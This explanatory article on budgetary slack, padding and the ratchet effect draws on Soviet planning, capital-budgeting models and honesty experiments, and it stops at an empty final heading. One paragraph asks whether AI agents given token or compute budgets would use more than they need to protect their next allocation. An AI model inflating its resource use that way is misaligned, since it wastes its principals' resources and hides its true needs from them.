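# Budgetary slack, padding and the ratchet effect in resource allocation

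## What are budgetary slack, padding and the ratchet effect?

Budgetary slack is the gap between what an organisation allots to one of its units and what that unit (a department, a shop, a public agency or a single manager, for example) needs to do its work. For a unit with a target to meet, slack also means the gap between what it could produce and the target. Padding is the deliberate overstatement of needs, or understatement of capacity, in a budget request. The ratchet effect develops over several budget periods. A unit holds back output, or uses more than it needs, because it expects its superior (such as a head office, a finance ministry or a central planner) to base the next target or budget on its current results.

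Suppose a department needs a budget of 80 to run for a year, but its head asks for 100 and gets it. The overstated request is padding, and the extra 20 is slack. The request succeeds because the head knows the department needs only 80 and the superior does not. Economists use the term "private information" for what a unit knows about its own costs or capacity that its superior cannot see.

Padding and slack often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a department needs 80 and requests 100, the request contains 20 of padding. If the superior grants 90, the slack is only 10. If the superior instead cuts every request by a fifth, the department receives 80 and has no slack, while a neighbouring department that honestly requested the 80 it needs receives 64, which is 16 too little. Slack can also appear without padding, for instance when a department requests exactly what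 it expects to need and its rent then falls.

Slack does not have to be secret. Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, cite a 1973 survey by Onsi in which top managers knew at least roughly how much slack their subordinates' budgets contained. They also cite Merchant's 1989 study of profit centre managers, which found that corporations allowed slack as a reward for superior performance. A superior who knows about the 20 and leaves it in place is in effect rewarding the department's head.

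### One budget, several uses

A budget is a plan in numbers for a fixed period, usually a year. *The Uses of Budgeting*, a chapter from a book on budgeting practice, traces the idea from the nineteenth-century British Treasury to private companies in the 1920s. Governments wanted to estimate and authorise the coming year's spending. Companies adopted the practice and put more weight on control. J. O. McKinsey, an early writer on business budgets, advised in 1927 that the budget should follow the firm's lines of responsibility, so that managers could compare estimates with results and hold specific individuals responsible. The practice has changed little since. When Dugdale and colleagues interviewed finance heads at 41 British companies for a 2006 study, one company had no budgeting process. The other 40 budgeted for a year at a time, and 37 of them did not change the budget once the year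 had begun.

The organisation therefore has to use one number for planning, allocation and evaluation, which gives the department's head conflicting incentives. For planning, the organisation needs the figure 80 so that it can work out what else it can afford. But the head gains from a figure of 100, which brings in 20 more to spend and makes the department look better when it is evaluated. Suppose the year goes a little badly and the department spends 85. With a budget of 100, the head has saved 15. The same work at the same cost would have been an overspend of 5 if the head had submitted an honest budget of 80.

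According to economic theory, as Schatzberg and Stevens describe it, letting subordinates help set their own budgets can benefit both them and their superiors, because subordinates can pass on what they know. But if superiors then judge performance against the budget, subordinates gain by biasing that information to get a budget that is easier to meet.

Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, describes how this happens over a year at one unnamed company. In mid-May the finance and strategy chiefs worked backwards from Wall Street analysts' estimates to a company-wide profit target. In June each division head prepared a forecast that the division would very likely meet but that was not low enough to infuriate the chief executive. The forecasts fell well short of the overall target, so everyone spent July bargaining over the gap, and the better negotiators regularly took on less of it. In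 September the divisions presented their plans and emphasized why they might miss them, because a more convincing case brought a lower target. Jensen compared five years of plans with results and found that the company had only ever hit its net income figure, while revenues and expenses were off by at least 10 percent.

Jensen argues that superiors adapt as well. Once they expect shaded reports, they counter the bias by overstating what their subordinates can do, and then nobody in the chain has a reason to give an accurate estimate. The cut of a fifth in the example above is a mild version of this response. Jensen's case is a well-observed anecdote, and he concedes that the evidence on the costs of such systems is not extensive, although he believes that fixing them could sometimes raise productivity by 50 to 100 percent. His reasoning about the conflict does not depend on that estimate.

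### Reserves and padding

A request above the expected need can be an honest reserve against uncertainty rather than padding. Suppose the department needs 80 in an ordinary year but has a one in ten chance of a repair that costs 15. If its head asks for 95 and explains that 15 is for the repair, the reserve is honest. The superior can see what the money is for and can refuse it or ask for it back at the end of the year. If the head instead raises the estimates for travel and supplies by 15 in total and never mentions the repair, the request is padded, even though the total is still 95.

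The disclosure matters because a superior who knows about the risks can pool them. Ten such departments with private reserves tie up 150 in total. If their repairs are independent, a central reserve of 45 would cover all the repairs in about 99 years out of 100. The superior can make that saving only if the departments report their risks separately from their ordinary needs.

The line can be hard to draw in real organisations, and Soviet industry is the classic case. Tony Cliff, a Marxist writer on the Soviet economy, describes managers who inflated their supply requests and reserves because they feared materials would arrive too late to fulfil the production plan. The shortages were real, so each manager had good reason to be cautious. But the requests overstated what the factories would use, and the hoarding made the national shortages worse, which gave other managers more reason to hoard.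 Cliff quotes the American economist Joseph Berliner's explanation that nothing checked the hoarding because holding stock carried no strong cost, such as an interest charge.

Researchers sometimes write as if padding and slack were the same thing. Prendergast, who surveyed all the managers in four large Irish organisations, refers to "budgetary padding or slack". This is often harmless, but it matters when someone tries to measure the problem. A researcher who sees only the final budget observes slack and has to infer padding, and an honest reserve can look like either.

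### The ratchet and its two directions

Ratcheting is when a superior sets a unit's next budget or target partly from its past spending or performance. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this rule the "ratchet principle" and described it as an almost universal feature of economic planning. The ratchet effect is the unit's response. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, use the term this way when they describe firms that learn the planner will revise their terms in light of their performance and underproduce to avoid demanding terms later. The paper attributes much of the effect to a lack of commitment, meaning that the planner cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

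Other writers use "ratchet effect" to mean the rule itself. Susan Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* applies the phrase to the Soviet planners' habit of raising targets, then describes how managers responded. The rule and the response need separate names because the rule can exist without the response, as Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) concluded in *The Ratchet Effect* from surveys of managers whose targets rose after good results. Evidence that this year's targets follow last year's performance therefore establishes ratcheting, but not that anybody held back because of it.

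The response takes opposite forms depending on what the superior uses to set the next target. Suppose first that the superior uses output. A plant can make 100 units, has a target of 80 and pays its manager a bonus for meeting it. If the plant makes 100, next year's target becomes 100, and any breakdown or late delivery will cost the manager the bonus. If it makes 82, the manager collects the bonus now and faces a target of 82. So the manager holds production to 82, and the organisation goes without 18 units it could have had. SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes a salesperson with a quarterly goal of $250,000 who sees halfway through the quarter that sales are heading for $300,000 or more, expects the boss to raise the goal, and slows down.

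Linz shows that Soviet enterprise managers received a bonus worth 40 to 60 percent of their monthly salary for fulfilling the annual output plan, and more for beating it. But planners set targets "from the achieved level", so a factory that beat its plan got a higher target the next year without a matching increase in materials. Managers therefore tended to stop near the target even when they could produce more. Some saved the spare materials for later plans or traded them for cash and favours. Others produced the extra output, kept it out of their reports, and held it back or sold it unofficially. During the perestroika reforms of the 1980s, policy makers lengthened the plan period to five years to relieve the pressure. Linz writes that this failed because bonuses still depended mainly on the annual targets.

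Now suppose that the superior gives each department what it spent the year before. The department that needs 80 and has 100 can do its work, spend 80 and hand back 20, but its next budget will then be 80 and the slack will be gone. If it spends all 100, it keeps its budget of 100. Like the plant that produces less than it can, the department that spends more than it needs is hiding private information to protect its future. Spending 80 would reveal that 80 is enough, just as making 100 units would reveal that the plant can make 100.

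Even a department that wants only enough to cover its needs faces this pressure. Suppose its needs alternate between 70 in a quiet year and 90 in a busy one, and the superior again sets each year's budget at the previous year's spending. If the department spends only 70 in the quiet year, it will be 20 short in the busy year. It can avoid this by spending 90 in the quiet year, but 20 of that is wasted. It wastes the money because it wants a reserve for real needs and the rule gives it no legitimate way to keep one.

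The ratchet effect is different from the effect of an expiring budget, which is money that a unit loses if it has not spent it by the end of the period. Expiry alone gives the department a reason to find some use for the spare 20 in the last weeks of the year, even if next year's budget is already certain. Ratcheting gives it a reason to spend even on things it does not want. Many organisations apply both rules, so a burst of spending in the final month is not enough by itself to tell which of them caused it.

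Soviet managers also ordered more inputs than they needed and pressed constantly for new investment. This was a response to the ratchet, as Linz says, but it differs from spending to protect a budget. The managers padded their input requests because they expected higher output targets and wanted to be able to meet them. They also exploited a rule that new capacity did not count towards a factory's targets until a state committee had certified it. By then, the manager usually had another project under way.

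### Where the ideas came from

The study of how budgets affect behaviour is usually traced to Chris Argyris's 1952 monograph, *The Impact of Budgets on People*. Parker (1984), however, identified accounting writers from earlier decades who had discussed the subject but whom the field had overlooked. According to Schatzberg and Stevens, Argyris proposed that people who help to set a budget would accept its goals more readily and work harder to meet them.

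The ratchet came into economics separately, through studies of Soviet planning. Berliner (1957), in *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, used interviews with Soviet émigrés to describe how managers coped with tight plans and chronic shortages. He gave separate chapters to the "safety factor" in the production plan and in the procurement plan, so he was already treating both output and inputs as places where a manager could hide a margin. Bhaskar (2014) cites the book in noting that the ratchet was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning, and adds that the same problem arises in capitalist firms.

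The term "slack" comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a company as a coalition of groups with different goals, and defined organizational slack as the amount by which payments to those groups exceed what the firm needs to run efficiently. This is much broader than budgetary slack, since it includes generous wages and comfortable offices as well as the surplus in a department's budget. Later researchers broadened the concept further, and *Modeling Organizational Slack*, which tested a new model on the accounts of 30 computer firms, called it a "fairly ambiguous construct".

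Michael Schiff and Arie Lewin brought the discussion of slack back to budgets in 1970 with *The Impact of People on Budgets* (reprinted in 2019), whose title and argument reverse Argyris's. They claimed that managers can best reach their personal goals with a slack budget, and so are likely to use their influence over the budget to get one. Three years later, 80 percent of the middle managers in Onsi's survey said that they bargained for slack, which supports the claim if their self-reports are accurate.

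Some organisations now give AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, budgets of computing time or tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text used to measure and bill a language model's use. If an agent's next budget depends on how much it used last time, does it have the same reason as the department to use more than it needs? Do agents actually do this?

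## Why would a unit ask for more than it needs?

A unit can gain from padding even when it has no next budget to protect. For example, a manager might propose a single project, never deal with the superior again, and keep whatever funding is left over. If the manager knows what the project will cost and the superior does not, the manager can gain by overstating the cost. Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, used a model of this kind to explain how private information leads to three habits of firms that look like bad management. Firms give units more than they need for their tasks, turn down extra spending that would more than pay for itself, and often demand a return on new projects that is above the market rate of interest.

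### A project whose cost only the manager knows

In a version with round numbers, the superior owns a firm and the project will bring the owner 100. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The manager learns the cost before asking for money and has no other funds, so the project can go ahead only if the owner provides enough to cover it. The manager keeps any excess, whether as cash, a larger staff or an easier year. The owner cannot check the cost, even afterwards.

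Suppose the owner asks each manager what a project costs and pays that amount. Every manager will claim 100, even one whose project costs 20, so the owner always pays 100 for a return of 100 and gains nothing. Offering a choice of payments does not help, because only the highest one matters. If the owner pays 30 for projects described as cheap and 60 for those described as expensive, every manager whose cost is below 60 will say "expensive". The owner could make that claim riskier by funding expensive projects only some of the time, but this brings no improvement when all costs in the range are equally likely. The owner can therefore do no better than to name one figure and pay it to any manager who accepts it.

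If the owner offers 50, the manager accepts whenever the cost is below 50, which happens half the time. The owner then keeps 100 − 50 = 50, so the expected gain is 25. The manager accepts an offer of *t* with probability *t*/100 and the owner keeps 100 − *t*, so the expected gain is *t*(100 − *t*)/100, which is largest when *t* is 50. Raising the offer from 50 to 51 would add a 1% chance of a project that leaves the owner about 50, which is worth about 0.5. But the owner would also pay 1 more for every project the manager would have accepted at 50, which costs 0.5 on average.

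| Owner's offer | Chance that the project goes ahead | Average slack if it does | Owner's expected gain | Manager's expected gain | Expected value lost on refused projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 20 | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 60% | 30 | 24 | 18 | 8 |
| 80 | 80% | 40 | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 100 | 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In every row the last three columns add up to 50, which is what the project would be worth on average if the owner could see the cost and pay exactly that.

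With the offer at 50, the projects that go ahead cost 25 on average, leaving an average of 25 in slack. If the firm requires a written request, the manager whose project costs 20 will ask for 50. Projects that cost between 50 and 100 do not go ahead, although each would return more than its cost. A project costing 80 would earn 25 percent, but the owner refuses it even if the firm can borrow at 5 percent.

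The owner knows about the slack and has no better option. Cutting the offer to 40 would reduce the average slack to 20, but the loss from projects that no longer went ahead would exceed the savings on the rest. A superior can therefore be right to leave slack in place. Antle and Eppen reached the same conclusion with a linear programming model in which the best policy sets a required return above the cost of capital. This rules out some good projects and usually leaves slack in others.

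The owner has to stick to the first offer of 50. Once the manager has turned it down, the owner knows that the cost is above 50 and would gain from making a second offer of 75. A manager with a cost of 45 who expects that second offer will also turn down the 50. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment*, a later article on the same problem, points out that rationing and high required returns both need something to stop the firm from expanding its investment afterwards. A fixed budget can do this, because the firm would have to bear the cost of raising more capital before it could invest more.

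The case for rationing capital also depends on how capital interacts with the manager's effort. In the model in *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms*, output depends on both. Some rationing is optimal if capital can replace effort, but it may not be if capital makes effort more productive.

Better information helps the owner directly. Suppose an inspection can reveal only whether the cost is above or below 50. If it is below, the owner offers 50 and the project always goes ahead. If it is above, the owner offers 75 and the project goes ahead half the time. The owner's expected gain rises from 25 to 31.25, the share of refused projects falls from a half to a quarter, and the average slack in a project that goes ahead falls from 25 to about 21. If the inspection costs more than 6.25, the owner is better off skipping it and accepting the slack.

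### Padding and cutting

In the example, the owner names a figure and the manager accepts or rejects it. In budget offices, the unit usually names a figure and the superior cuts it. This gives units a second reason to pad, which is to protect themselves against the cut.

Frederick Mosher wrote in *Program Budgeting* (1954) that administrators who expect higher officials to cut their estimates raise those estimates to the most they can reasonably defend, and sometimes beyond (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why managers pad budgets and build empires*, 2019). Outsiders call this padding, but the administrators can tell themselves that it is only common sense. Mosher added that some agencies pad as a favour to the reviewers, who can then announce cuts that do no real damage. Aaron Wildavsky described the same pattern in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), a study of how American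 federal agencies get their money, where reviewers cut because they expect padding and so give agencies a reason to keep padding.

The circle can be almost harmless. Under the cut of a fifth described earlier, departments that need 80 can all ask for 100 and get what they need. But each department would then gain by asking for 125, which would bring it 100. If they all do, the superior has to cut requests by 36 percent to get back to 80, and a department that honestly asks for 80 receives only about 51.

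Mosher's phrase about what an administrator can reasonably defend suggests a limit on padding. A department that does specialised work can defend much more padding than one that buys standard goods at published prices, because few outsiders know what the specialised work should cost. A uniform cut then leaves the specialised department with slack and the other short of money, even if both pad as much as they can defend.

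Under a uniform cut, an honest unit has to do its work on less than it needs or learn to pad. In a 1973 dissertation on government budgeting, Lewis Friedman found that when departments asked for more, the executive cut more from their requests but still recommended more money for them to the legislature. This does not prove that padding works, since a department that asks for more may need more. Friedman thought that departments asked for increases because they were advocates for their programmes, not because they were padding. But the executive believed that they were padding, and that belief is enough for the cuts to continue.

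Honest units have a better chance when the superior can tell them apart from units that pad. Wildavsky found that agency officials worked hard to win the trust of the congressional committees that reviewed their requests, which would make little sense if every agency faced the same cut. Prendergast (1999), in *Budgetary Slack in Ireland*, found something similar in 25 interviews at the four Irish organisations. An agricultural company had the least slack, and its finance department compared each budget with the previous year's and with any other yardstick it could find. One manager there said that finance understood the budget completely and left no room for slack. At a software company, managers could not propose inflated costs because they knew that head office watched outside suppliers' prices and could buy from them instead. A manager there said that anyone who came in 20 percent under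 budget would now look foolish.

Like the owner in the example who pays for an inspection, these superiors had reduced the unit's private information. The unit could then pad less, and the superiors had less reason to cut every request by the same amount. Truth-inducing schemes instead pay units for accurate forecasts.

### What managers say about their own padding

Most of the evidence from working organisations comes from asking managers. Onsi asked middle managers about their own behaviour in 1973, and 80 percent said they bargained for slack. Prendergast also asked managers about their colleagues, and 74 gave usable answers on a six-point scale. Agreement with statements implying that colleagues put slack in their budgets was 84 percent, but only 19 of the 74 managers, or about 26 percent, agreed on balance with the statements about their own cost centres. Prendergast suspected that managers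 were less honest about their own units, though people may also overestimate how much others pad.

The questions can also mismeasure slack. Prendergast took the slack measure from a 1993 study by Alan Dunk, and a typical item is the statement that the budgets for the manager's area are "safely attainable". An efficient manager with an honest budget might well agree, and a manager who padded the budget and then had a terrible year might not. Prendergast's interviews pointed to far more slack at the public utility than the questionnaire had recorded. Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher sets the true cost and can compare each request with it.

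Dunk found less slack among managers who helped to set their budgets, knew more than their superiors did, and were evaluated against the budget. He had expected the most slack among these managers, who had the opportunity to pad, the private information to get away with it, and a reason to do it.

One possible explanation is that managers give away information when they take part in budgeting. Kren and Maiga (2007), in *The Intervening Effect of Information Asymmetry on Budget Participation and Segment Slack*, found that participation has two offsetting effects on slack. It gives managers a chance to pad, but they also reveal private information during the discussions, which reduces slack. Prendergast heard of a case at the software company, which was losing money. Managers there felt that their superiors used the budget meetings to learn how each unit worked and then pressed for cuts in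 specific places.

Surveys disagree about how managers' participation in budgeting affects slack, as we would expect if the balance between these effects varies from one organisation to the next. Onsi found less slack where managers participated more, but Collins could not reproduce the result in 1978. Prendergast found no relation across the four organisations together, but at the public utility alone, slack rose with participation, with a correlation of 0.5.

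Studies also seem to conflict on whether tighter budgetary control reduces slack. Merchant (1985), in *Budgeting and the propensity to create budgetary slack*, found that managers seemed more inclined to create slack when a tight budget forced them to make frequent short-term adjustments to avoid overspending. Yet Taylor (2004), summarizing later research, cites Merchant as evidence that stronger controls reduce slack. Both can be true, because a tight target gives managers more reason to want slack, while close monitoring makes it harder to hide.

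A later study, Van der Stede's *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls* (2000), used a questionnaire to survey managers in Belgium. Managers under rigid budgetary control reported less slack in their units but concentrated more on short-term results. Units that had performed well in the past had looser controls and more slack. Taylor reports that the model accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in slack but less than 7 percent of the variation in short-term focus, so most of the variation in focus had other causes. Managers rated their own slack, and those under rigid control have more reason to deny having any, so some of the apparent reduction in slack could be underreporting.

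Van der Stede followed this with *The effect of corporate diversification and business unit strategy* (2001), which used data from 153 business units in 37 firms. Slack was higher in more diversified firms. This fits Antle and Eppen's reasoning, since a head office with many different businesses probably knows less about each. Tight controls and strong incentives went with lower slack, but the diversified firms did not rely on them more than the others did. Perhaps their head offices had not noticed the slack, or had decided, like the owner in the example, that it would cost more to remove than to leave alone.

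The surveys give some reason to doubt the model's assumption that managers take as much as they can get. Wentzel (2004), in *Do Perceptions of Fairness Mitigate Managers' Use of Budgetary Slack*, found that among managers who held private information, those who thought the budgeting process was fair had less slack in their efficiency targets. Resentment may partly explain padding, although managers with comfortable targets could have other reasons for their views of the process.

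### When slack is worth having

Slack can also bring benefits. Cyert and March argued that it helps a firm survive bad years because the firm can cut the excess before anything essential. A unit with some slack can also deal with a breakdown or a late delivery without waiting for its superior to approve more money.

Slack can also pay for experiments, since a department with nothing to spare cannot try an idea that will probably fail. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, argued that more slack encourages experimentation but weakens discipline over which projects continue, so innovation should rise with slack up to a point and fall beyond it. They tested this on data from 264 functional departments in two multinational corporations. Their argument justifies some slack, but not more for a department that already has plenty. Cyert and March had also noted that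 some innovation needs no slack, because pressure forces organisations to find short-term solutions.

Slack may also give managers a reason to look for good projects, as *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000) argues. In the earlier example, with the offer at 50, the manager expects to gain 12.5 from having a project to propose, and so would put in effort worth up to 12.5 to find one. If the owner could see the cost and paid exactly that, the manager would gain nothing from the search and might not bother, leaving the owner with no project. An owner might therefore prefer to know less about costs, provided that managers must search for projects and the owner cannot reward the search in some other way.

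A superior who allows slack may get more effort in return. In an experiment with MBA students, Schatzberg and Stevens found that participants acting as superiors who allowed more slack expected more effort from their partners and on average received it.

The wider evidence on slack and performance does not fit Nohria and Gulati's curve neatly. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* compared three measures of slack with later profitability and sales growth in US firms. Most of the relationships were curved, but the turning points lay mainly outside the range of the data. Within that range, more slack went with steadily better results on some measures and steadily worse results on others. *Organizational slack* found a curve of the opposite shape in data on 529 Taiwanese technology companies from 1997 to 2005, with the worst performance at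 middling levels of slack. These two studies covered the finances and performance of whole firms, while Nohria and Gulati studied innovation within departments, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But together they give a superior no general figure for the best amount of slack.

Removing slack is also risky. In a post for LSE Business Review, Van der Stede warned that past a certain point, the search for savings or extra profit turns into cooking the books. A manager with no margin can still meet the budget by putting off maintenance or moving a cost into next year's accounts, but neither saves the organisation money.

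However, a unit can get all of these benefits without hiding its slack. A superior can grant an open reserve for breakdowns, set aside money for experiments, or let managers keep part of what a good project saves. Padding instead gives the most money to the units whose costs are hardest to check, which are not necessarily the units with the greatest risks or the best ideas.

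## How much do people pad when padding pays?

In the standard laboratory test of padding, a participant playing a manager learns what a project costs, reports a cost to a superior, receives the reported amount and keeps whatever the project does not use. The superior knows only the range the cost falls in. Several later experiments adapt the version in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (2001), by Evans, Hannan and colleagues.

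In *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) drew each manager's true cost at random between 4,000 and 6,000 Lira, a laboratory currency. An imaginary headquarters paid whatever the manager reported, up to 6,000, and never learned the true cost. Every 100 Lira of padding was worth 83 cents to the manager. A manager with a true cost of 5,000 could double a base salary of $8.33 by asking for 6,000.

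A manager who cared only about money would ask for 6,000 every time, whatever the project cost. Researchers measure how far people depart from this by comparing the slack they take with the most they could have taken. If the cost is 4,743, a manager can take at most 1,257. A manager who reports 5,216 takes 473, or about 38 percent. Many papers call the remaining 62 percent the manager's "honesty", although people can have other reasons for asking for less.

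### How far people stop short

Evans and colleagues found that participants often gave up money to make honest or partly honest reports. In the experiment by Church and colleagues, managers who did not have to share the slack took 81 percent of what was available, which is closer to the predicted 100 percent.

In other experiments, participants set a production target and are paid for beating it, so they gain by understating what they can do. In a 1988 experiment by William Waller, a target of zero brought the highest pay, but participants set their targets at an average of 80 percent of the output they expected. In *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, Stevens (2002) pointed out that participants in these early experiments may have limited their padding because other people could see their output. In Waller's experiment the experimenters counted it, and in another the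 participants counted each other's. Participants in these experiments also had at most three rounds to learn how the pay worked.

To remove both problems, Stevens had 52 accounting students turn numbers into letters on private computers for five paid rounds. They earned $1.35 a round plus five cents for every unit above their own target. A typical student produced about 15 units, and so would earn $1.35 with an honest target of 15 and $2.10 with a target of zero. Stevens told them in the instructions that the company wanted targets to match their forecasts, but they were free to choose any target. In the final round, they set targets an average of 41 percent below their expected output.

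Slack depended on what the experimenter, who played the students' manager, could see. It averaged 60 percent of the maximum when the manager saw neither the target nor the output, 26 percent when he or she saw only the target, and 36 percent when the target and the previous round's output were both visible. Only the difference between 60 and 26 percent was statistically significant. Students who worked in complete privacy cared less about what the manager thought of their targets, but they were about as likely as the others to say that a low target was unethical. This could explain why they padded more but still took less than the maximum. However, slack in this group was still rising in the last round, as more students learned to take all they could.

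Individuals also varied widely around the averages. In every round and every condition, some of Stevens's students took all the slack and others took as little as possible.

Young (1985) ran an experiment that varied whether the superior knew a participant's productive capability. This had no significant effect on slack by itself, but participants felt more social pressure to be truthful when the superior knew their capability, and those who felt more pressure created less slack. Risk-averse participants created more slack, partly because a low target protected them against a bad round.

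Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006) traced part of this restraint to the wish to appear honest. They gave superiors a signal about the manager's cost and found that managers were more honest when the signal was coarse than when it was precise. More information therefore does not always make reports more honest, though it helps a superior who can use it to set better terms.

### When the superior can refuse

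Most real superiors can reject a budget, in which case the project does not go ahead and neither side gains from it. Economists call this kind of bargain an ultimatum game: one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the division or leave both with nothing. A superior who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the subordinate would ask for nearly everything. In practice, proposers commonly offer 30 to 50 percent of the money, and recipients commonly reject offers below 20 percent.

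Schatzberg and Stevens found that letting managers reject a proposed target cut slack by about half. Their 96 MBA students worked in pairs, with one setting a production target and the other acting as manager. Everyone played both roles for at least 20 rounds, so managers had a good idea of what was possible and could recognise a target that was too low.

The worker who set the target also chose how hard to work, which the manager could not see. With a target of zero, high effort raised the worker's expected bonus by 10 cents but cost 15 cents more than low effort, so a purely selfish worker would always choose low effort. Yet managers who allowed slack got the extra effort described earlier, which raised their expected earnings without lowering the workers' expected pay. A manager who rejected every low target would have lost that effort.

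People who ask for less when a superior can refuse may be acting honestly, or they may be afraid of rejection. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) separated these motives by changing the wording of the request. Suppose a project brings in 200. One subordinate states that it will cost 130, and another offers the superior 70 of the profit. The superior gets 70 either way, but only the first subordinate can be lying. When subordinates had the final say, those who had to state a cost took less slack. When the superior could refuse, the wording made no difference. Questionnaire answers suggested that participants in that case saw the task as a negotiation rather than a moral choice, and the researchers concluded that the right to refuse may crowd out honesty.

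Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, suspected another cause. Participants in the earlier experiment knew how much the superior earned, which may have made them think about fair shares instead of honesty. To test this, they had 60 pairs play a similar game for 20 rounds, with new partners each time. Every superior began with 100 laboratory dollars and had to spend all of it on the subordinate's salary. Only half of the subordinates knew the starting amount.

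| What the subordinate knew and did | Share of available slack taken | Budgets rejected | Superior's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the superior's pay, offered a share | 56% | 34% | 35 |
| Knew the superior's pay, stated a cost | 49% | 22% | 45 |
| Did not know the superior's pay, offered a share | 61% | 32% | 30 |
| Did not know the superior's pay, stated a cost | 41% | 29% | 49 |

Having to state a cost reduced slack by 20 percentage points when the superior's pay was hidden. The reduction was only 7 points when the pay was known, and could have been due to chance. The known-pay condition is the closest to the experiment by Rankin and colleagues, so the two sets of results do not conflict very much. The new finding is that the right to refuse does not rule out honesty when subordinates cannot easily compare their pay with the superior's.

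The explanation is less certain. Douthit and Stevens argue that honesty and fairness conflict because an honest report gives the superior all of the project's profit, so a subordinate who wants an even split has to lie. In support, they found that subordinates who knew the superior's pay cared more about even payoffs, and that this concern could statistically account for the difference between the two settings. But the subordinate also had a salary of 100, so if a project costs 100, an honest report leaves each side with 100. Subordinates who want a fair split have a reason to lie only if the project costs less than 100, or if they consider the project's profit but not their salary.

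In a second experiment, Douthit and Stevens let superiors choose the salary and keep the rest of their 100. Superiors paid about 30 on average. As before, subordinates who had to state a cost took less slack than those who did not, 51 percent compared with 66 percent. Higher salaries also reduced slack, but each extra dollar of salary saved the superior only about 40 cents, so superiors lost money by paying more. Superiors were also harder on stated costs than on offers that would have left them with the same amount. They seem to have been willing to lose money to punish what they took to be a lie.

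The practical lesson for a superior is to ask what the work will cost instead of inviting a bid. In the hidden-pay setting, this change in wording raised the superior's average profit from 30 to 49 without an audit or a truth-inducing scheme.

### Finding an excuse

In most organisations, padding a budget benefits more people than the person who does it. Extra money in a department may pay for a colleague's conference or spare the staff some overtime. Church and colleagues tested whether this makes padding easier to justify. They paired each manager with an assistant who had no say in the report. In half the groups, the two split the slack equally. The exchange rate was adjusted so that these managers earned the same amount from each 100 Lira of padding as managers who did not share.

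Honesty fell from 19 percent to 10 percent when the assistant shared the slack. The evidence for this drop is modest, since it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which relies on the researchers having predicted its direction. It made no difference whether the assistant could see that the manager had lied. Managers said they cared little about the assistant's opinion, whereas Stevens's students cared more about their manager's opinion when the manager could check on them.

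The managers might have wanted to help a lower-paid colleague. To test this, the researchers let another group choose between splitting the slack equally and keeping 80 percent of it. That group kept 80 percent in 78 percent of the cases where there was slack to divide, which suggests that helping the assistant was more an excuse than a goal.

The excuse also depended on a guess about what the assistant wanted. When the slack was shared, 43 of the 44 managers thought the assistant would prefer a padded budget, and none thought the assistant would prefer an honest one. In a second experiment, with 45 pairs at another university, the researchers asked the assistants in advance what the manager should report. Seventeen chose the most honest answer on an 11-point scale, which was to report the actual cost. Some may have said this to look good, but their answers changed what managers did. Average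 honesty was 62 percent among managers who learned that their assistant wanted an honest report, 25 percent among those who heard nothing, and 23 percent among those who learned that their assistant favoured padding. Hearing that the assistant wanted padding made almost no difference, probably because managers had already assumed it.

A department head who tells staff that the budget is padded for their sake may therefore be wrong about what they want. The result also suggests that staff who want an honest budget could reduce padding simply by saying so before the head submits it.

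### A manager in the middle

Real organisations usually have more than two levels, so a middle manager reviews other people's budgets and also submits one. Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill (2026), in *The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting*, studied this with groups of three. An employee and a manager each had their own project and reported its cost to an owner, who paid for any padding. In some groups the manager could set a limit on the employee's request, and the experiment automatically rejected anything above it. In the others, all requests went through. The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory with 147 business students in February 2020, and again in November with 168 students working from home.

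| | Laboratory, no limit | Laboratory, manager sets limit | Remote, no limit | Remote, manager sets limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' honesty | 51% | 65% | 49% | 72% |
| Managers' own honesty | 47% | 37% | 38% | 51% |
| Owner's income from employee's project (Lira) | 520 | 370 | 506 | 400 |
| Owner's income from manager's project (Lira) | 468 | 375 | 376 | 490 |
| Owner's income from both projects (Lira) | 988 | 745 | 882 | 890 |

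Employees padded less when managers could reject their requests, as in the two-person experiments. But owners earned less from the employees' projects, because rejected projects brought in nothing. In the laboratory, owners also earned less from the managers' projects and ended up about a quarter worse off overall. In the remote groups, managers reported more honestly, which roughly made up for the loss on the employees' projects.

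The limits were partly to blame. Managers knew only whether the employee's cost was in the lower half of its range (2,000 to 2,950) or the upper half (3,000 to 4,000). The project would bring in 4,000. In the earlier example of an owner who pays for an inspection, the owner's best response to learning that the cost was in the lower half was to offer enough to cover every cost in that half, which here would mean a limit of about 3,000. Managers set an average limit of about 2,700, so some employees with a true cost of 2,800 would have lost the project even if they reported it honestly. Employees also had to submit their requests without knowing the limit, so some of their apparent honesty may have been caution, as Abdel-Rahim and colleagues acknowledge.

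The researchers thought that reviewing other people's budgets might make managers feel they had done their duty and could now pad their own, or might make them think more about the owner's losses. In the laboratory, reviewing had no statistically significant effect on the managers' own honesty. In the remote groups, their honesty rose, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Managers who set limits from home also said they had considered the owner's feelings more, but this was only weakly related to how honest they were. The two experiments took place nine months apart, one before the pandemic began and one after, and the researchers did not randomly assign students between them. The difference in results therefore cannot confidently be attributed to remote work.

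### Small stakes and student samples

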